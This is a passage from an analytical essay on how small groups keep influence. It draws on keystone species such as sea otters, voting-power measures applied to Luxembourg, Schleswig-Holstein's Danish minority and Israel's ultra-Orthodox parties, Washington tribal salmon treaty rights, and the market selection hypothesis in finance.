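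Otters' effect on a reef depends on how many live there. Suppose a region has 630 otters and 1,000 kilometres of coast. If the otters all live along one 100-kilometre stretch, they reach the threshold there and can maintain a kelp forest. If they spread out evenly, there are only 0.63 per kilometre and they maintain no forest anywhere. Their share of the region's animals is the same in both cases. Similarly, 500 speakers of a minority language might keep a school and a shop running in their language if they live in one village, but might not manage either if they are scattered across a large city.

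### Keystone species

The otters show that a species can survive and still lose its effect, and that a small number of animals can have a large effect when they are above the threshold. Ecologists call a species a *keystone* if its effect is large and out of proportion to its abundance. Robert Paine introduced the term in 1969, after studying a sea star on the rocky Pacific shore of North America. The sea star eats mussels that would otherwise crowd out other species, so more species live on the shore when it is present.

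Power and co-authors (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, gave a formula for this, called *community importance*. Choose some trait of the community, such as the number of species or the amount of plant growth. Let *t*_N be its value in the intact community and *t*_D its value after the species has gone, and let *p* be the species' share of the community's total abundance, often measured as biomass (the combined weight of living things). Then

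community importance = [(*t*_N − *t*_D) / *t*_N] × (1/*p*)

The part in square brackets is the proportional change in the trait, and dividing by *p* compares it with the species' share. Take a predator that makes up 0.1% of the biomass. If removing it cuts the number of other species from 40 to 20, the proportional change is 0.5, and the score is 0.5/0.001 = 500. A score near 1 means that the species matters about as much as its share would suggest. (A negative score means that the trait increases when the species disappears.)

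Here are some invented examples:

| Species | Share of biomass | Fall in the trait if it disappears | Community importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| Dominant tree | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Common grass | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Rare herb | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 |

The predator and the tree have the same effect, although the tree's share is 500 times larger. The rare herb has almost no effect but a high score, because the score is its effect divided by its tiny share. The definition of a keystone therefore requires an effect that is large as well as disproportionate. Multiplying the score by the share gives the amount the community would lose without the species.

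The score can also change drastically as a species becomes rarer. Suppose, in the kelp model, that otters at full density make up 0.1% of the reef's biomass, and that the reef would lose all its kelp without them. Their score is then 1,000, because the 100% loss of kelp is 1,000 times their share. At 20% of full density, their share is about 0.02%, but the forest still stands and would still disappear without them, so their score is about 5,000. At 10%, the forest has already gone and removing the last otters would not affect the kelp, so their score is zero. The score is highest when there are just enough otters to sustain the forest.

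Some groups hold a value that puts them at a disadvantage, and their share is shrinking. Even if such a group has had a large effect at a small share, this is weak evidence that it will still have one at a tenth of that share.

A keystone species' effect depends on its position in the food web. Otters matter because urchins can destroy a whole kelp forest, and on many reefs no other predator eats enough urchins to take the otters' place. Northern California has had no resident otters since the fur trade, but it did have sunflower stars, large sea stars that also eat urchins, until disease wiped them out there in 2014. *Large-scale shift in the structure of a kelp forest ecosystem* concludes that the kelp forests lost their resilience with the sea stars, and urchin barrens spread during a marine heatwave. If two predators control the same prey, losing one may change very little until the other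 disappears.

The effect of each of Paine's sea stars on the mussels also depends strongly on water temperature, according to work cited by Soulé and colleagues. They also point out that wolves change where elk and deer feed, so wolves can protect plants even from animals they don't catch. Wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park in 1995. From about 1997, some patches of young aspen and willow grew taller, although elk numbers had not yet fallen dramatically. This was early evidence from a few patches, but it fits the idea that a small number of predators can affect a much larger number of prey.

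A typical rare species may not be a keystone. Soulé and colleagues looked at the mammals covered by about 44 US recovery plans and classed nearly half as strong interactors. For many of the others, including several mice and the Florida manatee, they found no known strong interactions, though often nobody had studied the question properly. Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on 'Keystone Species'* reports that researchers have applied the label to more than 200 species, and that some ecologists fear it has lost its meaning. In 1988, Foster and Schiel questioned whether even the otter was a keystone species.

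A group's share doesn't determine its effect. A group with a share of a tenth of one percent can maintain a forest if it is in the right place, it is dense enough there, and nothing else does the same job.

Like the pupfish, otters affect what happens without deciding it. They hunt urchins because they are hungry, and the kelp forest is a by-product. They can't decide to have less kelp, or bargain for protection by offering to leave the crabs alone.

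People make those decisions. In southeast Alaska, otters have multiplied since they were reintroduced in the 1960s, and they compete with commercial fisheries for crabs, clams and sea cucumbers. Mongabay's *Booming sea otters and fading shellfish spark values clash in Alaska* (2025) puts the cost to the shellfish business in the millions of dollars. The Marine Mammal Commission reports that state officials and some fishing groups have called for a cull. In Oregon, by contrast, aquariums and conservation groups are starting a three-year study of what it would take to bring otters back, according to OPB's *Elakha Alliance, Oregon Coast Aquarium join Seattle groups to study Oregon seafloor* (2026).

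A small group of people in an otter's position could also make demands. If only a dozen engineers know how to run a city's water system, they can threaten to stop work unless the city gives them what they want.

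## When a small group's votes count

The engineers have leverage because nobody else can do their job. A few voters can have similar leverage if neither side of a divided assembly can win without them. Such voters are *pivotal*, meaning they can turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it.

Suppose an assembly has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass anything. Two large blocs hold 49 seats each and a small bloc holds 2. No bloc can win alone, but any two can win together, so the small bloc's 2 seats are as useful to a partner as 49 would be. If three seats then move from one large bloc to the other, the split becomes 52, 46 and 2. The small bloc still has 2 seats, but it can no longer change any result because the largest bloc can win alone.

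The *Banzhaf index* measures this. For each bloc, it takes the number of ways the others could vote that would let this bloc's vote decide the result, and divides that count by the total for all the blocs. With 49, 49 and 2 seats, each bloc decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four possible cases. Each bloc therefore has a count of 2 and a third of the power. With 52, 46 and 2 seats, the counts are 4, 0 and 0, so the largest bloc has all the power.

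The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American jurist who worked on the problem in 1965. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had proposed a version without the final division in 1946. His measure is the fraction of cases in which a voter is decisive, which is one half for each bloc in the 49–49–2 assembly. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, warn that the Banzhaf index can only compare voters within one assembly. Comparing a party's power in two different parliaments requires Penrose's measure.

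Both measures are forms of the say test, because they depend on whether changing one voter's vote would reverse the outcome. But they treat every combination of votes as equally likely and ignore voters' preferences. Felsenthal and Machover defend this as isolating the power that comes from the rules alone. They compare this power to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful. A party's actual influence also depends on how skilfully it negotiates and on who is willing to negotiate with it.

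### Luxembourg in 1958

Luxembourg is the standard example of a voter with votes but no power. When six countries founded the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, they gave France, Germany and Italy 4 votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the Community's executive, the Commission, needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so they could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on such a proposal.

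Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other countries' votes in favour added up to exactly 11, one short of the 12 needed. That was impossible, because the other five countries each had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had 6% of the votes but a Banzhaf index of zero. If every country had voted at random, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time, but only by luck in Brian Barry's sense.

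*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that the textbook account, in which Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, is incomplete. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, a measure needed the support of four countries as well as 12 votes. If only France, Germany and Italy were in favour, they had enough votes but needed a fourth country, so Luxembourg could decide the outcome. This was true in only one of the 32 possible combinations of the other five members' votes.

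Luxembourg also cooperated closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. Suppose the three had agreed to settle their position by majority and then cast all 5 of their votes together. Luxembourg would decide the bloc's position whenever the other two disagreed, and the bloc would decide the Council's vote whenever exactly two of the three large countries were in favour. The probabilities of these conditions are 1/2 and 3/8, and multiplying them gives Luxembourg a Penrose measure of 3/16, the same as Belgium's. This calculation assumes that the three countries always voted as one.

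When the Community expanded in 1973, Luxembourg received 2 votes and the largest countries received 10 each, according to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 6% to about 3%, but its voting power, which had been zero, increased. Felsenthal and Machover attribute such gains mostly to blunders in allocating the votes.

### The Danish minority in Schleswig-Holstein

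The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein has a Danish minority, left on the German side of a border that has moved several times. Its party, the South Schleswig Voters' Association (SSW), also represents the local Frisians. Parties normally need 5% of the vote to enter the state parliament, but the SSW is exempt under what The Local (2012) describes as a special agreement made with Denmark in 1955. The SSW explains that it must still win enough votes to earn at least the last seat allocated, which takes the fewest votes.

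In the 2012 election the SSW won 4.6% of the vote and 3 of the 69 seats. The two largest parties, the conservative CDU and the centre-left SPD, had 22 each, according to DW, and the Greens had 10. The SPD and the Greens were three seats short of the 35 they needed for a majority. The SSW supplied those three, and the three parties governed until 2017 with a majority of one.

It might seem that the SSW's leverage grows with its vote. Here is how it did in three elections:

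| Election | SSW's share of the vote | Seats (of 69) | Penrose measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.6% | 2 | 1/4 | CDU and SPD governed together |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 3 | 1/8 | SSW joined the government |
| 2022 | 5.7% | 4 | 1/8 | CDU governed with the Greens |

In theory, the SSW was most powerful in 2005, when it had the fewest votes. Its two seats would have given the SPD and the Greens a one-seat lead, and DW expected it to be the kingmaker. But someone in the planned majority withheld their vote in the secret ballot for state premier. After four failed ballots, the SPD formed a coalition with the CDU instead. Together they had 59 seats, so they didn't need the SSW's two.

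In 2022 the SSW had the best state election result in its history. The CDU won 34 seats, one short of a majority, and the Electoral Bulletins of the European Union noted that it needed only one partner. Any of the other four parties could fill that role, so the SSW was easy to replace. The SSW's Penrose measure is the same as in 2012, because it counts every case in which the party's votes would be decisive, whether or not anyone wants to bring that case about.

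### Israel's ultra-Orthodox parties

Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, are a much larger minority. They make up 13.9% of the population but only 10.5% of eligible voters, according to official figures in The Yeshiva World's *ELECTION DEMOGRAPHICS* (2026). The difference is due to age, since 57% of them are under 19, according to an Israel Democracy Institute study reported by The Jerusalem Post. Their way of life costs them income, because many men study religious texts full-time instead of earning. But their share of the population is growing, so they aren't an example of a group diluted by competition. They matter here because they have used a pivotal position to protect a way of life that depends on state support.

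For decades, Israeli governments let ultra-Orthodox men put off the military service that is compulsory for most other Jewish Israelis for as long as they studied in a religious seminary (*yeshiva*). Governments also subsidised the seminaries. Two parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism (UTJ), were able to defend this arrangement partly because they were willing to change sides. As The Times of Israel's *Election aftermath is testing Haredi parties' bond with Netanyahu* recounts, Shas joined a centre-left government in 1992 and a centrist one in 2006, while UTJ joined one led by the right-wing Likud party in 2005. Over the past decade, though, both became a fixed part of the camp led by Benjamin Netanyahu, Likud's current leader.

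After the 2022 election that camp had 64 of the 120 seats in parliament, including 11 for Shas and 7 for UTJ. Either party could have ended the majority by walking out, yet they failed to get what they wanted most. The legal basis for the deferrals expired in June 2023. A year later, Israel's High Court ruled unanimously that the government had to draft eligible ultra-Orthodox men and could no longer fund seminaries for students who were required to enlist. The Times of Israel cites an estimate that this costs the seminaries 650 million shekels ($200 million) a year.

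A new law could have restored the exemption, but the coalition never passed one. Israel was at war and short of soldiers, some lawmakers wanted a more equal draft, and any law had to satisfy the court. The parties did win smaller concessions. In 2026 they reached an understanding with Netanyahu over the arrest of students who had ignored call-up orders. According to The Media Line's *Netanyahu Wants a 'Broad National Government'*, this understanding saved the coalition.

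The election of 27 October 2026 left Netanyahu's bloc with 53 seats. The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026) gives 48 to the bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, and 19 to two Arab-led parties, Ra'am and the Joint List. Eisenkot's bloc has since lost a member, which leaves 47. A majority takes 61:

| Added to Eisenkot's 47 seats | Total |
|---|---|
| UTJ (7) | 54 |
| UTJ and Shas (13) | 60 |
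| UTJ and Ra'am (15) | 62 |
| Ra'am and the Joint List (19) | 66 |

Eisenkot doesn't need UTJ if both Arab-led parties help him, but some of his allies refuse to rely on one of them, the Joint List. UTJ can offer him a way to do without the Joint List, though UTJ can't give him a majority, even together with Shas.

Eisenkot had promised voters an end to the exemption. According to The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot said planning to declare he can form government*, the draft agreement with UTJ would instead write an exemption for men who meet the criteria for full-time study into a Basic Law, the nearest thing Israel has to a constitution. A party with 6% of the seats got a would-be prime minister to negotiate a deal that would break a central campaign promise, which is good evidence that it has a say even if the deal falls through.

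On 6 December Eisenkot announced that he had formed a government, though without an agreement with UTJ. Ravid (2026) reports in *Israel's Eisenkot announces he's formed a government, vote expected this week* that UTJ's rabbis were divided and the party had not decided. Eisenkot had a week to hold a vote of confidence. According to Karmel, in *Eisenkot could continue coalition talks for another week or more*, both Arab-led parties were prepared to vote for the government if necessary, and Eisenkot hoped the announcement would pressure UTJ.

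### Exemption and steering

A group can use its votes to win an exemption from a rule that binds everyone else, or to decide what the rule is for everyone else, which one might call *steering*. A small party that "held the balance of power" may have used most of its leverage to win an exemption, though the phrase can suggest steering.

UTJ seems to have done that. On the day of Eisenkot's announcement, it said it had not discussed cabinet posts "even once" (The Jewish Chronicle, *Bennett faction defectors join Eisenkot's Yashar*). It listed three unresolved issues: the status of seminary students, the independence of ultra-Orthodox schools, and the religious "status quo". One of its leading rabbis had reportedly told negotiators to settle the students' legal status before trying to get the subsidies back (World Israel News, *Eisenkot offering major concessions on draft law to woo ultra-Orthodox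 parties*, 2026).

The policies on students and schools shelter the ultra-Orthodox, but the status quo also includes rules that bind other Israelis, such as the lack of civil marriage and the limits on public transport on the Sabbath. The Jerusalem Post's *Majority of Israelis support government that refuses haredi demands* reports a survey of 800 Jewish Israelis in which a majority opposed official policy on every religion-and-state issue tested. This is what one would expect if a minority were shaping policy, but it doesn't show how much of that influence is ultra-Orthodox, since the arrangements are as old as the state and other religious Israelis support some of them.

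Even a pure exemption affects other people. If one group doesn't serve, others serve longer, and somebody has to pay for the subsidies. Protecting an exemption may also mean changing institutions that everybody shares. For example, rabbis from one of UTJ's factions reportedly wanted lawmakers to promise a clause that would stop the High Court, the country's highest court, from striking down the new law (Weiss, 2026, *Ultra-Orthodox rabbis demand draft exemption pledges from all 48 Eisenkot bloc lawmakers*).

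When an ultra-Orthodox party puts a prime minister in office in return for an exemption, its votes also affect the country's wars, budgets and courts. But the party does little to shape policy on those matters, because it has traded its votes for the exemption. Gilad Malach, a researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, told The Times of Israel that the parties would join a left-wing bloc if it served their interests.

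The SSW was in an easier position because its exemption from the 5% rule was already law, so it could use its leverage for other things. It ran the ministry for justice, culture and European affairs. With a majority of one, the government needed all three SSW votes for any bill that the opposition resisted, including bills that had nothing to do with Danes. The SSW still used some of its leverage to protect its own community, as when the coalition restored equal funding for Danish schools, which the previous government had cut. Nobody can say exactly how its leverage was divided between the two aims, but the SSW took part in general government more than UTJ has asked to in its talks with Eisenkot.

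The SSW's exemption also differed from the ultra-Orthodox exemption from the draft, which keeps men out of the army but gives them no power over anyone. The SSW was exempt from an electoral threshold, which let its members sit in parliament and vote on laws for the whole state. It won 4.6% of the vote in 2012 and would have had no seats without the exemption.

### Vetoes and reserved seats

A group with a veto can block a decision however the other votes fall. In 1966 the Community's members settled a dispute with France by agreeing to keep negotiating whenever a country's vital interests were at stake. This gave each member an informal veto, which Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) say lasted until the mid-1980s. Luxembourg, whose vote could never have changed the result on a Commission proposal before, could now hold up a decision that the other five countries wanted.

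A veto can block a proposal but can't pass one. Suppose that six countries must all agree. They can vote in 64 ways, and the proposal passes only when all six vote yes. Any country could block it in that case by changing its vote. But a given country could turn only one of the 63 failures into a success, the one in which it alone objected. The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures for the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, which Felsenthal and Machover consider a useful refinement of Penrose's measure.

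A veto is therefore well suited to keeping an existing protection, but much less useful for restoring one that has been lost. Once the legal basis for the draft deferrals expired, the ultra-Orthodox parties couldn't protect their students just by blocking bills. They needed a majority to pass one.

Reserved seats guarantee a group a presence but may give it little power. A bloc with 2 reserved seats out of 100 can't change the result of a majority vote if another bloc holds 52. Slovenia combines reserved seats with a veto. Its Italian and Hungarian minorities have one seat each in a 90-seat assembly, and a law that concerns only their rights can't pass without their representatives' consent. This protects those rights strongly, but the minorities still have almost no power in most votes.

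### When pivotal power fails

A pivotal group loses its power most simply when someone else wins a majority. The group can't prevent this, because it depends on how everyone else votes. Two large parties can also form a majority at any time by joining forces, as they did in Schleswig-Holstein in 2005. In October 2026 the ultra-Orthodox parties had hoped to be kingmakers, but as the votes came in they began to fear a unity government that would exclude them, according to Ynet's *Shas and United Torah Judaism fear further losses*.

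The rules can change too. In the 49–49–2 assembly, raising the quota from 51 to 52 would leave the small bloc with no voting power, since 49 and 2 make only 51. Large parties have an obvious motive to remove rules that protect a small group, and the motive grows as the group uses its votes against them. According to Vickery (2012), a lawyer's blog post, the CDU threatened to end the SSW's exemption the last time the SSW looked likely to put the SPD in office.

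A group can also alienate voters. Shas took an uncompromising line against the draft and fell from 11 seats to 6 in 2026. According to Ynet's *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats*, this stance probably drove away religious and traditional voters outside the ultra-Orthodox community.

A small party that holds the deciding seats also needs partners who are willing to deal with it. The Arab-led parties won 19 seats in 2026, six more than Shas and UTJ combined. But The Indian Express reports that Netanyahu called relying on them unthinkable and that two leaders in Eisenkot's bloc had pledged not to do so. Ra'am did join a governing coalition in 2021, so the refusal isn't absolute. While it lasts, a party may gain little from having enough seats to decide who governs.

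The small group can also be the unwilling side. If the bloc with 2 seats would never join one of the two large blocs, it can't threaten to leave the other. The ultra-Orthodox parties weakened their position this way by tying themselves to Netanyahu, and UTJ regained some leverage in November 2026 by declining to endorse either candidate for prime minister.

Finally, a group has to be big enough to win a seat. In Israel's 2026 election, each of the 120 seats corresponded to roughly 47,000 votes, and a party needed at least 3.25% of the vote to enter parliament. Two new ultra-Orthodox parties had about 9,000 votes each in the partial count reported by Ynet, and neither won a seat. A group that made up one in 21,000 of the people who voted would have cast about 270 votes.

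## Enforceable rights to a resource

A group too small to decide who governs a country may still own property, and it doesn't lose that property just because other people outvote it. In western Washington State, about twenty Native American tribes have a legal right to up to half of the salmon that people can catch without harming the stock. In the 1970 census, shortly before a court recognised this right, Native Americans of all tribes made up about 1% of the state's population.

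### The treaties and the loss of the fishery

Isaac Stevens, the first governor of Washington Territory, negotiated six treaties with the tribes in 1854 and 1855. Three-quarters of the roughly 10,000 people in the area were Native. The tribes gave up millions of acres for small reservations and $207,500, but kept the "right of taking fish" at their "usual and accustomed" places, "in common with all citizens of the Territory". Broches reports in *Fish, Politics and Treaty Rights* that this right was the only point tribal leaders insisted on in the first negotiations.

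Fish were so plentiful that neither side expected to have to divide them. In its 1979 review of the treaties, the U.S. Supreme Court described how that changed. Large-scale canning began in the 1890s, and non-Native fishers came to dominate the catch. Some installed fish wheels, machines that could scoop up salmon by the ton. State regulations then pushed the tribes out further. One rule banned commercial net fishing for steelhead trout but let everyone use a hook and line. Nearly all the fish would have gone to the 145,000 other licence holders, because there were only a handful of treaty fishers.

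By 1974 the tribes were taking about 2% of the salmon and trout harvest in the treaty area. Some 800 Native people fished for a living, alongside more than 6,600 others, so they made up 11% of the commercial fishers.

The state argued that the treaties gave each Native person the same opportunity to fish as any other citizen. Under that reading, Native people's share of the fishing opportunities would shrink with their share of the population. The roughly 7,500 Native people of the 1850s would have had 75% of the opportunities in a population of 10,000, but the same number would have had 0.2% in Washington's 1970 population of 3.4 million. If the right belonged to the tribes as groups, their portion would stay the same as the population grew, and newcomers would have to share the other citizens' portion.

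### The Boldt decision

In 1970 the federal government sued Washington State on behalf of seven tribes, and more tribes joined later. The tribes claimed as many fish as they needed. The federal government proposed half the catch or the tribes' needs, whichever was less. The state's Department of Fisheries eventually offered a third of the catch, while its Department of Game said the treaties guaranteed no share.

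In *United States v. Washington* (1974), Judge George Boldt of the federal district court awarded the tribes 45% to 50% of the harvestable fish passing through their traditional grounds. Harvestable fish are those left after enough have escaped to spawn. The share applied to each river and each run separately, so the state couldn't make up for an empty river with extra fish from another.

Washington's supreme court barred the state Department of Fisheries from carrying out Boldt's order, the Department of Game refused to obey it, and non-treaty fishers openly broke it. Boldt took over supervision of much of the fishery, with help from federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies. A federal appeals court wrote that, apart from some school desegregation cases, no federal court decree of the century had met such concerted resistance. Protesters burned Boldt in effigy and were still doing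 so in 1979, he told The New York Times in an interview quoted in the Washington Secretary of State's *Remembering Boldt Decision 40 years later*.

The Supreme Court upheld the tribes' right to a share by six votes to three in 1979. The majority accepted that "in common with" could mean either equal access or a share of the fish. It chose the second meaning because it reads treaties as the Native signatories would have understood them. The interpreters had explained the treaty in a trade jargon of about 300 words, which lacked equivalents for many of its terms, and Governor Stevens had promised that the treaty would secure the tribes' fish. The majority found it inconceivable that the tribes had given up their land for a chance to compete with thousands of settlers.

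Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, argued that the treaties guaranteed only access, which Native people needed because settlers were claiming the land they crossed to reach their fishing places along the rivers. He pointed out that the same clause gave other citizens a right to fish, and nobody thought it promised those citizens a percentage. This is a serious objection to the claim that the text sets a 50 percent share. The majority answered that an equal split is the usual way to divide something held in common when an agreement names no other proportion.

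The 50% is a maximum. The Court limited the tribes to what they need for "a moderate living", so the entitlement is

tribes' entitlement = the smaller of half the harvestable fish and the tribes' needs

Suppose a river has 60,000 harvestable fish and a tribe needs 20 for each member. A tribe of 2,000 would need 40,000 but could take only 30,000, or half. A tribe of 500 could take 10,000, or 17%, and a tribe of 10 could take 200, or 0.3%. The majority said explicitly that half the run would be far too much if a tribe dwindled to a few members or gave up fishing for other work. The right therefore protects a tribe when other populations grow, but the tribe's share can fall if its own population declines or its members give up fishing as a way of life.

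### From a share to a say

A right to half the fish would mean little if the state alone could decide when and how the tribes fished. Boldt's ruling in *United States v. Washington* therefore let the tribes regulate their own members. The state could step in only if conservation required it and there was no other way to preserve the run. This led to *co-management* of the salmon fisheries by the state and the tribes, who don't always agree. A news item from Northwest Treaty Tribes' *State of Our Watersheds at Salmon Homecoming* mentions a year in which they planned to seek separate federal permits for fishing in Puget Sound.

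Managing the catch doesn't give the tribes control over roads, logging or building, which can destroy the fish before anyone catches them. In 1982 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the treaties secured a share of the available fish but no minimum number, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1983). Under that ruling, the state could honour the treaties even if the fish disappeared. A larger panel set the ruling aside in 1985 and left the question to be decided in a more specific dispute.

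The dispute that followed was about culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads. A badly designed or neglected culvert can stop salmon from swimming upstream to spawn. In 2001, 21 tribes sued the state over culverts under its roads, and in 2013 Judge Ricardo Martinez ordered repairs. Among culverts that each blocked at least 200 metres of upstream habitat, the state had to fix enough by 2030 to reopen 90% of the blocked habitat. The Supreme Court heard the state's appeal in 2018 and, with one justice not taking part, split four to four. The tie left the lower court's ruling in place but set no precedent. One more vote for the state could have ended the multibillion-dollar repair programme.

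The treaties also exempt the tribes' fishers from state licence fees, but the culvert order goes well beyond an exemption, because it tells the state what to do with its own roads. It also gives the tribes a say, which they have used. The Daily World's *Costly salmon recovery effort heads toward mediation* reports that the Puyallup Tribe agreed to let the state leave some culverts in place where little habitat lay behind them. In return, the state would restore a creek that offered salmon better prospects. The tribe wanted something different from what the judge had ordered, and the state changed its plans. (A handful of other tribes objected to how the state had handled the Puyallup deals, and accused it of secrecy.)

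### Half of a shrinking run

By June 2025 the state had corrected 176 of the culverts, according to its transportation department (WSDOT, 2025), reopening about 655 miles of potential habitat, or roughly 55% of what the most significant barriers had blocked. WSDOT expected to have another 155 to 175 barriers under construction contracts in the current two-year budget period. The legislature had already allocated nearly $4 billion, and WSDOT's *Fish Passage Cost Management Report* (2024) estimated that the department needed a further $5 billion to reach 90% and deal with newly identified barriers and failing culverts.

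The state has told the tribes it can't meet the 2030 deadline, and in 2025 the two sides asked the judge to send the case to mediation. W. Ron Allen, chair of the Jamestown S'Klallam Tribe, said the tribes would seek the same amount of restored habitat but might accept a later date. He also wanted to put the most productive streams first. A Seattle Times analysis had found that for every barrier the state fixes, nine others upstream and two downstream still wholly or partly block fish. In Port Angeles, the state planned a replacement that could cost $100 million on a stream with ten impassable barriers further up. Even so, WSDOT's *Federal court injunction for fish passage* reports that surveyors have found salmon or steelhead spawning upstream of more than half of the projects built in recent years.

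The salmon are mostly doing badly. Of the 14 kinds of salmon and steelhead in Washington that are federally listed as at risk of extinction, six are improving and eight are struggling or in crisis, according to the Washington State Recreation and Conservation Office. Ed Johnstone, chair of the Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, notes in *Habitat loss is eroding tribal sovereignty* (The Daily World, 2026) that none of the listed stocks in the tribes' region has recovered since 1999. Tribal fishers have cut their catch of Chinook, the largest salmon species, by at least 60% since the 1980s.

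A catch can fall much faster than the run it comes from, because the fish needed for spawning come off the total first. Suppose a river needs 40,000 spawning fish to sustain its run:

| Fish returning | Harvestable | Tribes' half |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0 |

When the run halves from 100,000 to 50,000, the tribes lose five-sixths of their catch, though their share of the harvestable fish is still 50%. At 40,000, there are no harvestable fish, so the tribes catch nothing even though they keep their right to half.

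So the right protects the tribes from losing fish to other fishers, but protects them much less from the effects of population growth. Washington adds more than 100,000 people a year, which brings more roads, buildings and polluted runoff. The culvert order addresses part of one cause. It covers only the state's culverts, while the tribes' fishing areas contain more than 15,500 public and private culverts that restrict fish. In the past five years, regulators have also approved over 200 new seawalls and similar shoreline structures, which damage spawning grounds.

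### Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock

A treaty right can also fail completely. The 1867 Medicine Lodge treaty set aside a reservation for the Kiowa and Comanche in what is now Oklahoma, and the Apache joined them under a separate treaty. Under the Medicine Lodge treaty, the tribes could give up common land only if three-quarters of the adult men signed, which looks like a strong veto.

In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to break up the reservation. Each member would receive an individual plot (an *allotment*), and the government would buy the "surplus" and open it to settlers. A government agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so by that count 81% had signed. A later payment roll listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short of the number required. If men aged 18 to 20 were included, it was 87 short. The tribes also said that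 the interpreters had lied about the terms, for example by telling them the price was $2.50 an acre. The actual price was $2 million for an estimated 2.15 million acres of farming and grazing land, or about 93 cents an acre.

The tribes protested to Congress, but in 1900 Congress put the agreement into effect through an amendment to a bill about a reservation in Idaho. A Kiowa leader, Lone Wolf, sued. The government opened the land to settlers in August 1901, while the appeal was pending.

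In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim without deciding whether there had been fraud or too few signatures. The Court reasoned that neither mattered, because Congress could override a treaty with a tribe and judges could not inquire into Congress's motives. If the tribes had been injured, the Court said, they should ask Congress for relief. Lawyers call Congress's authority over tribal affairs *plenary power* (Clark, 2004, *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*).

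The 1900 law had reserved 480,000 acres as common pasture, but Congress opened that to buyers too in 1906. According to Indigenous America Calendar's *January 5, 1905* (2022), the tribes' land eventually shrank from 2.9 million acres to 3,000, and 90% of the allotted land was lost. Across the United States, Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887, when allotment became national policy, to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended it. Much of that loss came before the *Lone Wolf* ruling in 1903, so the ruling can't have caused it all, but it showed tribes that the courts wouldn't prevent further losses.

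### Who enforces the claim

Both groups of tribes had a written treaty, and both organised to defend it. The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache held general councils, sent delegations to Washington and hired lawyers. The main difference was their opponent. In *Lone Wolf* the Court acknowledged its earlier decisions describing tribal land rights as sacred, but said those cases concerned states or individuals, whereas this one concerned Congress.

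A case from two years later supports this explanation. In *United States v. Winans* (1905), the Court ruled for the Yakama, one of the peoples who had signed Stevens's treaties, against the owner of fish wheels that shut them out of a traditional fishing place. Attitudes to Native Americans had hardly changed since 1903, but this time the tribe's opponent was a private business.

The Washington treaties are older than the state, which joined the Union in 1889, and federal treaties override state law. The age of the claim gave the tribes a strong argument against the state, but no protection from the federal government, which is older than the treaties and was a party to them. Congress considered proposals to end the tribes' fishing rights three times between 1962 and 1964 and rejected them all. Congress can still cancel a treaty right, but the courts now expect it to do so explicitly, which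 makes an accidental loss less likely.

A written claim alone wasn't enough, even against the state. The treaties had the same wording when Native fishers caught most of the fish, when they caught 2%, and when Boldt awarded them up to half. But in the 1970s a federal court became prepared to run the fishery itself if the state refused to comply.

The tribes did control some of what led to that. Their leaders had insisted on the fishing clause in the 1850s, and their fishers kept fishing in defiance of state rules and took their case to the press and the courts. Without that persistence, Boldt might have had no lawsuit to decide. They also had allies, including the Native American Rights Fund, which represented tribes in the case. But the tribes couldn't appoint the judges, order federal agents onto the rivers, or make the government sue for them. A group with about 1% of a state's population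 can have a right to half of a valuable resource, but only as long as somebody more powerful is willing to enforce it.

The federal government sued Washington State on the tribes' behalf in 1970, but it has not always been on their side over salmon. On the Columbia River, mostly outside the area of Boldt's ruling, salmon have to get past large federal dams. In 2023 the government made a deal with two states, a conservation group and four tribes, including the Yakama (all four are listed in Missoula Current's *States, tribes get partial victory in Columbia basin salmon battle*). It promised to spend $1 billion over a decade on restoring salmon and supporting tribal energy projects. A new administration withdrew from the deal in 2025, and the plaintiffs went back to court against the government. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered changes to how the dams run, which AP's *Judge orders changes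 to Columbia and Snake river dam operations* (2026) describes as narrow.

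## Survival and price impact in financial markets

The tribes in Washington State get their half of the salmon only because a court enforces it, but a buyer in a market can affect prices just by buying. Economists have argued for decades about how much traders still affect prices after losing nearly all their wealth. The traders in these arguments are usually held back by mistaken beliefs rather than by their values, so only part of the theory may apply to groups whose values put them at a disadvantage.

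The debate goes back to a 1953 essay in which the economist Milton Friedman defended floating exchange rates. A blog post, *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3*, summarizes his argument that speculators who sell a currency when it is too cheap and buy it when it is too expensive won't make money in the long run and will soon have to look for other work. Economists turned this into the *market selection hypothesis*, which holds that traders who forecast badly lose their wealth to those who forecast well, and their beliefs then stop affecting prices. Much of finance theory relies on the hypothesis to justify treating prices as if accurate forecasters set them.

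In this literature, a trader *survives* only if their share of total wealth or consumption doesn't go to zero. A trader who keeps getting richer, and so loses out only in Bostrom's relative sense, still counts as extinct if their share goes to zero.

### Why a tiny fortune can move prices

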